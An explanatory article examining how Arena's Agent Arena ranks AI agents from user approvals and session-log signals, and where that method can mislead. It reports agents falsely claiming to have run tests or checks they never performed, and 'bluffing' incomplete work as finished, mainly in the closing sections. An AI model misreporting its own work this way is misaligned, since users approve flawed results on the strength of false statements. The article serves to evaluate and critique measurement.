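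Much professional work depends on facts that aren't on the web. A search agent can check what a statute says, but not whether a memo correctly describes the client's contract or whether a total matches the client's invoices. It also can't detect omissions, because an answer that lists three valid defences but leaves out the one that would win the case contains no false claim.

The checkers can also make mistakes, such as repeating an error that many websites share or missing a recent court ruling. Adjusting their probabilities to be right on average doesn't make them right in every field. They could overestimate the accuracy of medical claims and underestimate that of legal claims, and the two errors would cancel out. Arena's announcement doesn't include error rates by field, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score for law is due to the answers rather than the checkers.

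Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. This is plausible for casual visitors who would otherwise check nothing, but a specialist may know which source is out of date or which exception applies.

The check also leaves out a model's statements about its own work, which can't be checked against any website. Arena gives the example of a model that writes that it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. The omission hardly matters in a chat about history, but people who give an agent a whole job rely on such statements.

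### Why Agent Arena has no battles

Agent Arena uses sessions from Agent Mode, in which visitors give jobs to an agent that can search the web, write files and run commands. In one week around the launch, Arena (2026) counted about 160,000 tasks. About a quarter involved writing or debugging code, and others included research, planning and producing documents. Sessions averaged more than 16 tool calls, and coding sessions produced an average of about 1,000 lines of code.

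To compare two such pieces of work properly, a voter would have to read 2,000 lines of code or try out two programs. The job may also take several rounds of instructions, and the two agents would soon need different instructions. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses head-to-head voting to compare agents that operate a computer. Agent Arena instead gives each user one agent and records how the session goes.

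Arena chooses the agent's main model at random. If users chose it themselves, those with the hardest jobs might pick the strongest model, which would then fail more often than it deserved to. At launch, Arena recorded five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
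| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands to recover from a failed one | Session log |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Session log |

Bash is a program for controlling a computer through typed commands.

### Estimating a model's effect

For each signal, Arena estimates how much using a particular model changes the result:

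effect of a model = average result with that model − average result if every model were equally likely

Suppose users approve 70% of the tasks done with model A, 60% of those done with B and 50% of those done with C. If each model were equally likely to be assigned, the average would be 60%, so the models' effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If Arena assigned A to half of the sessions and B and C to a quarter each, the plain average would be 62.5%. Arena corrects for unequal assignment by weighting the sessions.

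It then averages the effects across the signals and calls the result "net improvement". It gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking reflects how the agents perform now. The method could also measure the effect of an agent's tools or standing instructions, but the first ranking randomised only the main model.

Like a Bradley-Terry score, net improvement depends on which models are in the pool. If a model with a 20% approval rate replaced C, the average would fall to 50% and A's effect would double to +20, even though A hadn't improved. Claude Opus 5 led on 13 August 2026 with +12.19%, according to Arena (2026). In a later Arena ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 had +20.35%. The difference doesn't measure how much Claude improved, because Arena had added many models and changed how it calculated at least one signal.

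### Two signals that could reward mistakes

The original steerability signal counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes and fixes nine when corrected, while another makes one mistake and fails to fix it. The first would score 90% and the second 0%, although most people would rather work with the second. On 30 September 2026, Arena began assessing every reply it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts.

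Bash recovery had the same weakness, because it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if that command was unrelated to the original problem. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with "bash reliability", which measures failures per command. An AI judge now decides whether a failure was the agent's fault, because the old rules sometimes treated a correctly run test or a search with no results as an error.

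These changes were sensible, and Arena explained them publicly. They also show that measuring behaviour still involves deciding what good work looks like, because someone has to choose which of the recorded user clicks and agent commands count, and how much.

### Categories and costs

Agent Arena added costs and categories on 17 August, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The Work category covers office tasks such as documents, planning and professional research. Code includes data analysis and automation, and Chat ranges from creative writing to questions about personal life. Of the tasks Arena analysed, 69.1% fell under Work, 39.0% under Chat and 38.8% under Code, with many in more than one category.

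Rankings differed between categories. Claude Opus 5 led overall and in Work at its "high" effort setting, but GPT-5.6 Sol led in Code. Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall and third in Chat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked more than 20 places lower in Chat than in Code. The Work ranking is therefore the most relevant one for a company that wants an agent for office work. However, the Work label describes the task and doesn't identify who requested it. In one published example, the user requests a report on systems for testing thermal insulation, and that user could be an engineer or a student.

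To measure costs, Arena divides each session into tasks and counts at most the first three. Later tasks cost more because the agent has to process everything that came before, and people stay longer with models they like. Counting whole sessions would therefore make popular models look more expensive than they are.

The figures below are from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, which uses a new scale. Costs and times are medians per task.

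| Model and effort setting | Coding Index | Task completion score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1487 | 1338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1380 | 1334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1329 | 1346 | $8.38 | Not available |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1291 | 1293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | 1275 | 1237 | $1.65 | 23 minutes |

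Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 107 points on the index but by only four on task completion, where Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead of both. Most of Fable's lead must come from the other signals (praise, steerability and bash reliability). Sonnet and Opus cost about a quarter as much as Fable, so someone who mainly wants the task finished could choose either, though Fable might be worth the extra money to someone who expects to spend hours correcting an agent.

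The order also differs from that of Arena's chat ranking for software. Gemini 4 Carbon led the chat ranking on the same day but was seventh on the Coding Index, where Claude models took the top three places. The effort settings may differ, but votes on short answers about programming seem to be a poor guide to which agent will do best on a whole program.

### What users still decide

Agent Arena still relies heavily on human preference. Three of its five original signals came from users, as do three of the four that Arena listed for coding in November. The November list dropped tool hallucination. Users now judge whether a single result is good enough, rather than which of two is better. Since October, they have also chosen between pairs of images in some sessions, and Arena counts those votes in its image rankings.

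Judging one result is closer to what a client does than comparing two. Users know what they wanted and can often try the result, for example by opening the website the agent built. If a button doesn't work, they will probably complain. But they are still lay voters when they judge a financial model or a legal document. They may also praise an agent for being polite, or approve a report because it looks professional.

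Assigning models at random makes the users of each model similar at the start, but it can't make them notice errors. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and get 60 right. All 40 of model X's failures are obvious, but 20 of model Y's look like successes.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 60 | 60 |
| Failures that users notice | 40 | 20 |
| Failures that users miss | 0 | 20 |
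| Recorded success rate | 60% | 80% |

The table assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click a button. Y appears much better than X, although X does at least as many tasks correctly and Y's errors are more dangerous.

### Checks that agents never made

Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a multi-part request. When they fail, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents incomplete work as finished instead of pointing out the gap. Arena calls this "bluffing". An Arena representative said on Product Hunt that users have to watch agents constantly if the agents don't check their own work.

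For its Alignment Index, released on 8 October 2026, Arena analysed 90,000 sessions with 27 models and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they had never performed. If an agent falsely says it has compared every figure in a budget with the original invoices, the user may approve the budget because of that statement, and the approval raises the recorded success rate.

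The signals from the session log might also miss this. An agent that skips a test produces no failed command, so its bash reliability doesn't fall. But the log shows which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, so someone who reads it can often tell whether a check took place, even if the user who approved the work could not.

Other errors appear only after the session has ended. A spreadsheet may work until someone adds a row, and a contract may seem fine until the two sides disagree about it. Arena could look for such errors by asking users about the work again a few weeks later, or by paying professionals to inspect a random sample of approved tasks. Even a few hundred inspections would show roughly how often approved work is wrong, and whether users miss errors more often with some models than with others.
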